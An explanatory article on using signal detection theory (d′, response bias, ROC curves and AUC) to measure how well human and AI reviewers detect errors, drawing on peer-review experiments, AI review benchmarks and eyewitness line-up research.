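# Signal detection theory for measuring how well human reviewers detect errors

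## Why is counting the errors a reviewer catches not enough?

Signal detection theory is a method from statistics and psychology for measuring how well an observer tells two states apart, such as whether or not a faint tone is playing. It measures that ability separately from the observer's willingness to say "yes, I hear it". Radar researchers and experimental psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, and it is now also used in medical diagnosis, memory research and machine learning.

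Signal detection theory applies just as well to people who check work for mistakes, such as a referee reading a manuscript, an engineer reviewing a code change, or someone reading the log of an AI agent's steps. The two states are work that contains an error and work that doesn't. The "signal" is an actual error, and each item the reviewer judges, such as a report, a code change or a log, is a "case".

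In many tests of reviewers, researchers simply plant errors in a piece of work and count how many the reviewer finds. William Baxt and colleagues tested journal reviewers this way in 1998, using a manuscript with ten major errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), the 203 reviewers found about a third of the errors, and 68% missed that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

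Other journals' reviewers did no better. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*, 1997). The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. A later, larger experiment used three accepted papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. Between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers read each paper and spotted, on average, between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing and peer review.

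Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of AI agents on several research fields for a few weeks, which produced 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. At three working days each, which they think is probably too little, checking them all would take one person more than seven months. They suggest that a field could hand some of its reviewing to agents once audits show that agents judge no worse than people do. They cite the older planted-error experiments as evidence that human reviewers set a low standard, so it matters what those experiments measured.

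Counting caught errors is not enough because a careful reviewer and one who objects to almost everything can get the same score. Suppose a reviewer finds seven out of ten planted errors. The reviewer may have read closely and know the field, or may have objected to nearly every paragraph and included seven of the errors by chance. A reviewer who declares every sentence wrong would get ten out of ten without having understood any of them.

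Low scores are just as ambiguous. A referee who finds a fatal flaw on the third page has little reason to list the other nine errors, and one who half suspects a mistake may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Even when the researchers report that a referee "did not notice" the unsupported conclusion, they are partly guessing, because the written review shows only that the referee did not mention it.

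The ambiguity gets worse when an experiment compares conditions. Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers do better when the authors' names are hidden or when reviewers have to sign their reports, and found no significant difference. But signing could plausibly make reviewers read more carefully, which would raise the count, and also make them hesitate to report doubtful objections, which would lower it. An unchanged count could therefore mean that signing has no effect or that it has two effects that cancel. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that short training packages produced modest improvements in the *BMJ* experiment, but a course could do that merely by encouraging reviewers to write down more of their doubts, without making them any better at seeing errors.

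Tests of AI reviewers have used the same design. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a set of language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. The worst, a paid tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. These rates aren't directly comparable with the journal reviewers' third, because the papers and errors were quite different. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments, while Reviewer3 made 125. Litvak notes that the more successful systems generally raised more issues, and acknowledges not measuring how many of those issues were real.

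Two rows in Litvak's results show why the missing number matters. GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning caught 60 errors and made 421 comments. At high reasoning effort, it caught 56 and made 278. Judged by catches alone, the extra reasoning didn't help, though Litvak warns against reading anything into a gap of a few errors. If most of the 143 additional comments were mistaken, the high-effort setting is a much better reviewer, because it caught nearly as many errors with far fewer false alarms. If most of them were correct, which is possible because the original papers had faults of their own that Litvak did not assess, the setting without extra reasoning is much better.

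### Four outcomes

These studies don't record how the reviewer treats work that has no errors. Once a test includes such work, every yes-or-no judgement falls into one of four categories.

| | Reviewer flags the case | Reviewer passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Case contains an error** | Hit | Miss |
| **Case is clean** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In a "correct rejection", the reviewer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong. The name is unfortunate in this setting because it has nothing to do with rejecting a paper.

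The four boxes hold only two independent pieces of information, one per row. In the top row, the hit rate is the share of flawed cases that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. In the bottom row, the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the reviewer flags, and the correct rejection rate is the remainder. Counting only the errors a reviewer catches can give the hit rate but not the false alarm rate.

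"Sensitivity" has different meanings in medicine and signal detection theory. Doctors use it for the hit rate and call the correct rejection rate "specificity", so a radiologist who reports a sensitivity of 84% means that readers flagged 84% of the cases with disease. Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall" and use "precision" for the share of flags that are right. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the ability to tell flawed work from correct work, regardless of how readily the reviewer flags work, and the hit rate alone cannot measure it. The other half of performance is response bias, a general readiness or reluctance to flag, which does not imply prejudice.

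### Evidence and criterion

To separate sensitivity from response bias, we need an account of how a reviewer reaches a judgement. Signal detection theory uses one that goes back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. Someone comparing two nearly equal weights will sometimes call the lighter one heavier, and the frequency of that mistake shows how far apart the two sensations are. In the 1940s, radar researchers faced a similar problem when they had to decide whether a trace was a target or noise. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the mathematics to human observers who, like reviewers, are given one stimulus at a time and must answer yes or no. David Green and Swets set out the theory at length in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) and criticised older methods of measuring perception for mixing up what people could sense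 with what they were inclined to report.

After examining a case, a reviewer has some sense of how wrong it looks. Signal detection theory treats this sense as a quantity, called the evidence of error, on a scale from "looks fine" to "certainly wrong". This evidence is unreliable. A serious mistake in an unfamiliar method may leave hardly any impression, while a correct but unusual analysis can look very suspicious. The same reviewer might also react differently to the same page when tired.

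The evidence forms a normal distribution, or bell curve, over many clean cases and another, further up the scale, over many flawed cases. The two curves overlap because some clean cases look worse than some flawed ones. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same standard deviation, which can serve as the unit of measurement.

The reviewer decides by setting a criterion, the amount of evidence above which they flag a case. The hit rate is the portion of the flawed curve above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the portion of the clean curve above it. Lowering the criterion therefore raises both rates. (Plotting one rate against the other as the criterion moves gives the ROC curve.) Instructions and incentives can shift the criterion. The best place for it depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is, not on any fact about the case.

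The mathematics takes only a few lines. Put the centre of the clean curve at zero and the centre of the flawed curve at d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), so that d′ is the distance between them in standard deviations. Let the criterion sit at k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false alarm rate = Φ(−k)

The function z undoes Φ: it turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is very nearly 1. Applying it to both lines gives

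z(hit rate) = d′ − k

z(false alarm rate) = −k

Now subtract the lower line from the upper one. The criterion cancels, and what remains is the measure of sensitivity:

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

Because of this cancellation, d′ doesn't depend on how readily the reviewer flags work, even though both of the observed rates used to calculate it do. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from clean work. A reviewer with no bias toward flagging or passing work judges about 69% of cases correctly at a d′ of 1, about 84% at 2, and about 93% at 3.

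For response bias, the natural reference point is halfway between the two curves, at d′/2, where a reviewer misses flawed cases exactly as often as they accuse clean ones. The measure c is the distance of the criterion from that midpoint, k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates, it is

**c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]**

A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily. Some published tables leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so it helps to check a paper's formula before reading its results.

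### Three reviewers

Imagine three reviewers who each judge 100 flawed cases and 100 clean ones. The balanced reviewer misses flawed cases as often as they flag clean ones. The eager reviewer flags anything that looks even slightly doubtful. The indiscriminate reviewer flags 84 of every 100 cases, whether or not they are flawed.

| | Balanced | Eager | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
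| False alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Percent correct | 84 | 74 | 50 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.99 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.00 | −1.03 | −0.99 |

Counting only catches would rank the eager reviewer first and the other two equal, even though one of those two has no ability to tell errors from correct work.

Percent correct is an alternative that exposes the indiscriminate reviewer. But it puts the balanced reviewer ten points ahead of the eager one, although according to the model they are equally good at telling flawed work from clean. Both have a d′ of about 2, and the small difference between their d′ values comes from rounding the rates. They differ only in their criterion, c, which is about one standard deviation lower for the eager reviewer. Percent correct also depends on the mix of cases. If 90 of every 100 cases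 were flawed, the eager reviewer would score 93% and the balanced reviewer would still score 84%, even though neither had changed.

The two kinds of difference call for different remedies. An editor who wants fewer false alarms from the eager reviewer can ask them to flag errors only when they are more certain. If the reviewer complies, they will perform much like the balanced one. The same request won't help the indiscriminate reviewer, who needs more knowledge, more time or better tools.

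The formulas don't work for rates of 0 or 1, because z has no finite value there. A reviewer who catches all 25 flawed cases would probably have missed one in a longer test, so a standard correction counts 24.5 catches out of 25, a rate of 0.98. Similarly, it counts zero false alarms on 25 clean cases as half a false alarm, a rate of 0.02. With this correction, a reviewer who flags all 50 cases has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.98. Their d′ is exactly 0, as it should be, because they haven't distinguished flawed cases from clean ones. If many reviewers' rates need correcting, though, the test was probably too short or too easy, and the correction doesn't fix that.

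What, then, of the journal reviewers who found a third of the errors? Take a hit rate of 0.33 and try out some false alarm rates. If they also objected to 33% of the things that were correct, their d′ was 0 and they might as well have tossed coins. At 10% it was 0.84, a modest ability. At 0.7% it was 2, which makes them every bit as discerning as the balanced reviewer, with a criterion 1.4 standard deviations towards reluctance. I doubt that the truth lies at either end, but a count of catches can't rule out any of the three. (The sum is also rougher for a manuscript with ten errors in it than for yes-or-no verdicts on whole cases, since someone has to decide what counts as one correct item.)

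A study can fill the gap by also giving reviewers sound work and recording what they object to. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built on real scientific papers, partly does this for AI systems. It includes 15 clean copies from each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, and a panel decides which of the flags on those copies are clearly false. However, its "false-positive rate" is the number of false flags divided by all the flags a system raised on the clean copies. A false alarm rate divides by the number of correct items instead, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. On the machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69. The false-positive rate, by the benchmark's definition, therefore rose from 9% to 13%, while the number of false flags per clean copy fell from 0.8 to 0.6.

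## Which number best summarises a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct work?

The best single summary is usually the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Calculating it requires reviewers to rate how suspicious each case looks, not just flag it or pass it. If researchers have only yes-or-no verdicts, d′ is the next best choice. Many studies use neither, and most of the alternatives change when a reviewer becomes more willing to flag cases, even if the reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct work.

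The table adds a cautious reviewer to the balanced and eager ones described earlier. Each judges 100 flawed cases and 100 clean ones, and all three have a d′ of about 2.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (recall) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| False alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Percent correct | 74 | 84 | 74 |
| Hit rate minus false alarm rate | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
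| Diagnosticity ratio | 25.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| A′ | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| d′ | 2.05 | 1.99 | 2.05 |

Like percent correct, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate gives the balanced reviewer a higher score. With equal numbers of flawed and clean cases, the two measures always rank reviewers the same way, because one is a rescaling of the other. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, traces percent correct to 1884, when a forecaster named Finley used it to grade tornado predictions. Within a year, a critic pointed out that someone with no skill could score highly by always giving the more common answer.

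The diagnosticity ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. It makes the cautious reviewer look nearly thirteen times as good as the eager one.

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real errors, which matters to anyone who has to follow up every flag. But it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewer. If only 10 of every 100 cases had errors, the balanced reviewer's precision would drop from 84% to 37%. F1, which is popular in machine learning, combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It also depends on the mix of cases, and it doesn't count correct rejections. A reviewer who flags every case in this test gets an F1 of 0.67, slightly above the cautious reviewer's 0.66.

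### Drawing the curve

A yes-or-no test gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate, which is a single point on the reviewer's ROC curve. Ratings give several points from the same test. Suppose a reviewer rates 50 flawed and 50 clean cases from 1 (certainly fine) to 5 (certainly wrong), with these invented results:

| Rating | Flawed cases | Clean cases | Hit rate at this cutoff | False alarm rate at this cutoff |
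|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns show the hit rate and false alarm rate at each criterion. Under the strictest criterion, only a 5 counts as a flag. The reviewer gave a 5 to 25 of the 50 flawed cases and 2 of the 50 clean ones, so the hit rate is 0.50 and the false alarm rate is 0.04. Counting the 4s as flags too brings the totals to 31 flawed cases and 5 clean ones, or rates of 0.62 and 0.10. Each further step adds the next rating down, until every rating counts as a flag. Each pair of rates is a point on a graph, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Straight lines join the points, starting from the bottom left corner.

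A reviewer with no ability produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect reviewer's curve goes straight up the left side and along the top, with an area of 1. To find the area for this reviewer, divide the space under the curve into vertical strips. Each strip is a trapezoid (the leftmost one is a triangle), and its area is its width times its average height:

0.04 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.69 + 0.26 × 0.82 + 0.50 × 0.94 = 0.82

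The AUC is the chance that the reviewer rated a randomly chosen flawed case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 2,500 such pairs. The flawed case has the higher rating in 1,886 of them and ties in 345, so the AUC is again (1,886 + 172.5) / 2,500, or 0.82. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, noted that statisticians already knew this quantity from the Wilcoxon test, a standard way of comparing two groups by rank. They used the connection to work out standard errors for the AUC and the number of cases a study needs.

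The same reasoning connects AUC to d′. If the evidence of error follows two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a random flawed case and a random clean one has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The flawed case looks worse whenever that difference is above zero, so

**AUC = Φ(d′/√2)**

A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92, and a d′ of 3 to 0.98.

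Researchers can also calculate an "AUC" from one yes-or-no point by drawing straight lines from it to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot. But the area under those lines is (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, so it has the same faults as the difference between the two rates. For the balanced reviewer it is 0.84, the same as percent correct.

### Every measure implies a curve

Swets argued that every measure of performance depends on a theory, including percent correct as well as d′. For any measure, the pairs of hit and false alarm rates that produce a given value form an ROC curve. Anyone who uses the measure to compare people with different criteria is assuming that real reviewers move along that curve when they become more or less cautious.

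Suppose the balanced reviewer, who catches 84% of errors with 16% false alarms, becomes cautious enough to flag only 2% of clean cases. They will still catch 70% of errors if hit rate minus false alarm rate stays the same, 47% if d′ stays the same, and less than 11% if the diagnosticity ratio stays the same. The last figure is so low because a constant ratio implies a straight line through the bottom left corner of the ROC plot, as Rotello and Chen (2016) point out in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*. An experiment can test these conflicting predictions.

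Researchers often recommend A′ (pronounced "A-prime") as a way out, on the grounds that it makes no assumptions about distributions. From a single point, one can work out the largest and smallest areas that a well-behaved ROC curve through that point could have. A′ is roughly the average of the two. When the hit rate H is at least as large as the false alarm rate F, the usual formula is

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

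Taking the average assumes that the real curve runs halfway between the extremes, which it may not. Like every other measure, A′ implies its own curve. The balanced reviewer's A′ of 0.90 implies that they could raise no false alarms and still catch 62% of the errors. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, object that the assumptions behind d′ are at least clearly stated, whereas those behind A′ usually go unmentioned and look implausible once stated.

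Swets compared the curve each measure implies with many real curves from studies of perception, memory, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, lie detection and other subjects. When he plotted z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate), the real curves were close to straight lines, mostly with slopes between 0.7 and 1.0. On those axes, a constant d′ gives a straight line with a slope of exactly 1, while percent correct and the simple difference give lines that bend sharply. He gave percent correct and its relatives a D, d′ a C, and measures that let the slope vary a B. He recommended the area under a smooth curve fitted to ratings.

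### Does a reviewer simply know?

An obvious objection is that a reviewer's evidence of an error may not be graded, let alone follow a bell curve. If a paper reports 7 out of 20 mice as 45%, a reviewer who does the calculation knows it's wrong, and one who doesn't has no idea.

Threshold models formalise this objection. Suppose a reviewer recognises an error with probability p, and otherwise guesses, flagging a share g of the remaining cases. They never mistakenly "recognise" an error in a clean case, so all of their false alarms are guesses. Then

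hit rate = p + (1 − p)g

false alarm rate = g

As the reviewer guesses more freely, the two rates trace a straight line from a hit rate of p at the left edge of the graph to the top right corner. Rearranging the equations gives p = (H − F)/(1 − F), which psychologists call the correction for guessing. If the reviewer can also recognise clean cases with the same probability p, the false alarm rate becomes (1 − p)g, and p is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. That difference would therefore be an exact measure of ability if reviewers always either knew the answer or guessed.

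If the reviewer only ever knew or guessed, the correction for guessing should give the same p at every cutoff. In the invented ratings, it gives 0.48 when only the 5s count as flags, then 0.58, 0.68 and 0.76 as the cutoff drops. Low ratings evidently carry some information, which pure guesses could not.

Most of the real curves that Swets collected bend in this way, and he concluded that threshold models clearly conflict with the data. That's good evidence against them as a general account, but it's weaker for reviewers, for two reasons. First, ratings can produce a bent curve even if knowledge is all-or-nothing, because a person who definitely knows about an error might rate it 4 one time and 5 another. A stricter test would use instructions or rewards to shift reviewers' criterion, then check whether the curve still bends. Second, the fields Swets lists don't include checking written work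 for mistakes. Arithmetic slips might well behave more like a threshold than shadows on an X-ray do, while doubts about a study's design seem graded. Ratings are the safer choice in either case, since counting pairs to get the AUC doesn't require either model to be true.

### Asymmetric curves

The invented curve has another feature that d′ can't handle. Here is the d′ that a researcher would calculate if the reviewer had given only yes-or-no verdicts at each cutoff:

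| Ratings that count as a flag | d′ |
|---|---|
| 5 only | 1.75 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.59 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.41 |
| 2 to 5 | 1.17 |

For the same reviewer, cases and ratings, d′ falls by a third as the criterion becomes more lenient, because the ROC curve is asymmetric. It rises steeply at the left and then flattens out early. The curve is nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 0.67, when z(hit rate) is plotted against z(false alarm rate).

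The slope equals the standard deviation of the evidence from clean cases divided by the standard deviation of the evidence from flawed ones. A slope of 0.67 means that flawed cases vary about one and a half times as much as clean ones in how bad they look. That's plausible for reviewing, since some errors are obvious and others are barely noticeable. The same shape can also arise when a reviewer skips some pages. Cases with errors only on those pages look clean, so the reviewer can catch them only by flagging nearly everything. The curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

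If the curves are asymmetric, comparing d′ between two groups can be very misleading. Reviewers who are cautious about flagging errors would get different values from equally able reviewers who flag them readily, just as this reviewer does at different cutoffs. Swets gives an example in which d′ drops from about 2.7 to 1.3 along a single curve.

The remedy is d_a, which uses the slope s:

**d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]**

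d_a is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. When s is 1, it equals d′. For the invented reviewer, d_a is about 1.38 at every cutoff. The area under the smooth curve is Φ(d_a/√2), which is 0.84. The trapezoids gave a slightly smaller area, 0.82, because their straight edges lie below the curve.

A single yes-or-no point isn't enough to estimate the slope, which d_a requires. Swets advised collecting four or more points where possible. Otherwise, d′ is most trustworthy when reviewers miss flawed cases about as often as they flag clean ones.

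### Choosing between two versions

Another approach, forced choice, removes the criterion instead of correcting for it. Reviewers see two versions of a passage, one with an error and one without, and say which is flawed. They can't pass both out of caution or flag both out of eagerness. They may still favour whichever version comes first, but researchers can cancel that out by putting the flawed version first half the time.

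Percent correct is a good measure when reviewers pick the flawed case from a pair, because their choice doesn't depend on a criterion. If each pair combines a random flawed case with a random clean one, the share of correct choices should equal the AUC, whatever the shape of the distributions. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 should choose correctly 92% of the time, but would get only 84% of yes-or-no verdicts right, even without bias.

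However, forced choice is a poor model of real review, because an editor doesn't receive a correct copy of the manuscript alongside the flawed one. With two versions of the same text, a reader can compare them line by line and find the one sentence that differs. This removes the hardest part of reviewing, which is noticing that a sentence deserves attention at all. Researchers can avoid that by pairing different documents, but comparing two unrelated pieces of work isn't a natural task either. Forced choice also doesn't measure how often the reviewer would raise a false alarm in practice. It's useful for finding out whether people can recognise a certain kind of error once they look at it, but not for predicting how many they'd report.

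### Perfect scores

Another problem with d′ arises when reviewers are good. A reviewer who catches 17 of 20 flawed cases and flags none of 20 clean ones has a false alarm rate of 0, which makes d′ infinite.

The correction introduced earlier, called the 1/(2N) correction, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. Here the false alarm rate becomes 0.025 and d′ is 3.00. The log-linear correction instead adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. The hit rate is then 17.5/21, the false alarm rate is 0.5/21, and d′ is 2.95.

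The two corrections nearly agree, but neither adds information about the reviewer, and the resulting d′ depends heavily on how many clean cases the test included. For a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.85 and no false alarms, the 1/(2N) correction gives a d′ of 2.68 with 10 clean cases and 3.61 with 100. A researcher comparing groups that saw different numbers of clean cases could mistake the effect of test length for a difference in ability. The log-linear correction has the advantage of applying to every reviewer, whereas 1/(2N) changes only perfect scores. Ratings also help, because a reviewer who flags no clean cases may still have rated some of them 2 and others 1, and the AUC uses that difference.

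### Police line-ups

In eyewitness research, the choice of measure influenced police practice. A line-up contains one suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. In a simultaneous line-up, the witness sees everyone at once. In a sequential line-up, which psychologists proposed in 1985, the witness sees one person at a time and says yes or no to each. A hit is picking a guilty suspect, and a false alarm is picking an innocent suspect.

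A 2011 review of the experiments found average hit and false alarm rates of 0.52 and 0.28 for simultaneous line-ups, and 0.44 and 0.15 for sequential ones. So witnesses who saw people one at a time identified fewer innocent people but also fewer culprits. The diagnosticity ratio was 1.86 for simultaneous line-ups and 2.93 for sequential ones, and the reviewers judged the sequential procedure superior. About 30% of US police jurisdictions adopted some form of it, as did Canada and the United Kingdom.

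But the ratio also rises when witnesses simply become more cautious, just as it does for the three reviewers at the start of this section. Mickes and colleagues showed this with confidence ratings from an earlier experiment that used only simultaneous line-ups. Counting every identification of the suspect gave a ratio of 9. Counting only those that witnesses made with at least 90% confidence gave 43. (The ordinary d′ formula wouldn't have exposed the problem. It gives 0.63 for the simultaneous averages and 0.89 for the sequential ones, but it isn't suited to a task in which people pick one face out of six.)

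They then ran three experiments of their own. Participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office, saw a simultaneous or sequential line-up, and rated their confidence. The researchers compared the areas under the left-hand part of the ROC curves, because a witness who picks at random from a fair line-up of six will choose the innocent suspect only one time in six. Among 598 students, the area was 0.13 for simultaneous line-ups and 0.09 for sequential ones, a significant difference in favour of simultaneous line-ups. Among 631 people online, the areas were 0.22 and 0.20, and the difference was not significant. There was also no significant difference among a further 556 people, who saw line-ups in which the innocent suspect closely resembled the thief.

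The first online experiment shows how the ratio can mislead. If we count only identifications made with at least 60% confidence, sequential witnesses had a hit rate of 0.359, a false alarm rate of 0.056 and a ratio of 6.4. Simultaneous witnesses had a lower ratio, 5.4, when identifications at any level of confidence are counted. But if we count only their identifications made with at least 70% confidence, they had a hit rate of 0.432 and a false alarm rate of 0.057. The simultaneous procedure could therefore catch more culprits than the sequential one at almost the same risk to innocent suspects.

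Critics replied that a line-up has three possible outcomes, because a witness can pick the suspect, a filler or nobody, and that ROC analysis combines the last two. Wells, Smith and Smalarz (2015), in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information that is critical*, argued that this hides evidence, because the choice of a filler is also evidence about the suspect. Wixted and Mickes (2015), in *ROC analysis measures objective discriminability*, answered that policymakers need to know which procedure better sorts the guilty from the innocent, and that the curve measures this. Rotello and Chen added that the diagnosticity ratio combines the same two outcomes, so the complaint is no reason to prefer it.

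A more serious difficulty is that the rules of a task can change its curve even if memory stays the same. Rotello and Chen simulated witnesses with identical memories in both procedures. When the first "yes" ended the sequential line-up, its curve fell below the simultaneous one, because lenient witnesses often picked a filler before they reached the culprit. When witnesses could switch to a better match later on, the two curves coincided. Mickes and colleagues had shown their participants every photograph but counted only the first "yes". When they recounted to allow a later, more confident choice, the students' results hardly changed, but the gap in the first online experiment largely vanished. (The referee who stops at the first fatal flaw presents a similar problem.)

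Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020, *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*) built a signal detection model for each lineup procedure to separate the effect of witnesses' memory from the effect of the procedure's rules. They fitted both models to old and new experiments and found little or no difference in the underlying ability to recognise the culprit, though witnesses shown sequential lineups were more cautious. They acknowledge they could have missed a small difference.

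Their sequential model assumes that the line-up ends at the first "yes", but police often don't enforce that rule. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) estimates a d′ of 1.96 for simultaneous line-ups and 1.69 for sequential ones, using a laboratory study of 6,230 people who always saw every photograph. For 348 real line-ups in Houston, the estimates are 2.93 and 2.03. The Houston figures are much less certain because nobody knows which suspects were guilty, so the model had to estimate that as well. The argument for sequential line-ups based on the diagnosticity ratio no longer holds, but the advantage of simultaneous ones seems modest and depends on how the police run the procedure.

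Even a clearly higher curve might not settle which procedure to use. Mickes and colleagues hold that the procedure with the lower curve should never be used, because anyone who wants fewer false alarms can use the better procedure with a stricter criterion. Yang and Moody (2021), in *Use and Misuse of Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in Eyewitness Identification*, object that the area under the curve gives every false alarm rate equal weight, although some may occur more often than others. They add that a better procedure helps only if investigators choose a sensible criterion. They would compare procedures by expected utility, which weighs each outcome by its probability and by how good or bad it is. In their example, one way of composing a line-up gives better results than another if police act only when a witness picks the suspect, but worse results if police also treat the suspect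 as guilty when the witness picks a filler.

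## How readily should a reviewer raise an objection when errors are rare?

A reviewer should require more evidence before objecting as errors become rarer, and less as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. Signal detection theory combines both considerations in one formula. When errors are rare but serious, a reviewer who follows the formula perfectly will still be wrong in most of their objections.

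### The cheapest criterion

Suppose a reviewer has read a case and puts the probability of an error at p. If they flag it, they gain V_H for a hit or pay C_FA for a false alarm. If they pass it, they gain V_CR for a correct rejection or pay C_M for a miss. Flagging is the better bet when

p × V_H − (1 − p) × C_FA > (1 − p) × V_CR − p × C_M

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) > (V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)

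The left side is the odds of an error after reading. By Bayes' theorem, these are the odds before reading, P(error)/P(correct), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often flawed cases produce this evidence than clean ones do. So the reviewer should flag when

**likelihood ratio > [P(correct)/P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]**

Call the right-hand side β. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the criterion is d′ × c, so the best criterion is

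**c = ln(β)/d′**

Suppose that 5% of cases contain an error, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, correct verdicts earn nothing, and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.5. Then β is 19 × 1/10, or 1.9, and the best c is about 0.43. With that c, the reviewer catches about 63% of the errors and flags about 12% of the clean cases. The table compares this with other policies for the same reviewer over 1,000 cases, counting a false alarm as one unit of cost.

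| Policy | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 500 |
| Get the most verdicts right (c = 1.96) | 6 | 3 | 64% | 447 |
| Pay the lowest cost (c = 0.43) | 31 | 113 | 22% | 300 |
| Have no bias (c = 0) | 39 | 215 | 15% | 329 |
| Flag everything | 50 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

Under the lowest-cost policy, only about 22% of flags are correct. An editor who judged reviewers by precision would prefer the second policy, which lets 44 of the 50 errors through. Even a much better reviewer, with a d′ of 3, would be right in only about half of their flags at their best criterion. So when errors are rare, low precision doesn't mean that a reviewer is poor. With these costs, it's worth flagging anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong.

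The calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. If authors stop reading a reviewer's comments after fifty false alarms, later objections are less useful, and the reviewer should require stronger evidence before objecting.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same formula to people who check an AI assistant's work. They describe over-reliance as a misplaced criterion, in which the person demands too much evidence before objecting, given the stakes. (They call this criterion "too lenient", meaning lenient towards the AI, which corresponds to a high c.) Reflexive suspicion is the opposite mistake. They are developing a commercial test in which candidates must correct false statements and leave true ones alone. They have tried its grading rules only on simulated candidates, so they have not yet shown that their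 description of over-reliance explains how people behave.

People may also accept an AI's mistakes because they can't recognise them. With a d′ of 0.5 and the same costs and prevalence, the best c is 1.28, and the reviewer catches only 15% of the errors. So someone who approves nearly everything may be using a sensible criterion, given how little ability they have to detect errors. Urging them to be more suspicious could make things worse. If they moved to a c of 0, the cost per 1,000 cases would rise from 484 to 582, which is more than the cost of having no reviewer.

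### People miss more when targets are rare

Real observers become more reluctant to report a target as targets get rarer, and they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms.

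Fingerprint comparison is closer to reviewing, because the examiner must judge whether two prints match. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge 100 pairs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% came from the same finger. They made more mistakes on whichever kind of pair was rare, but only if they learned after each judgement whether they had been right.

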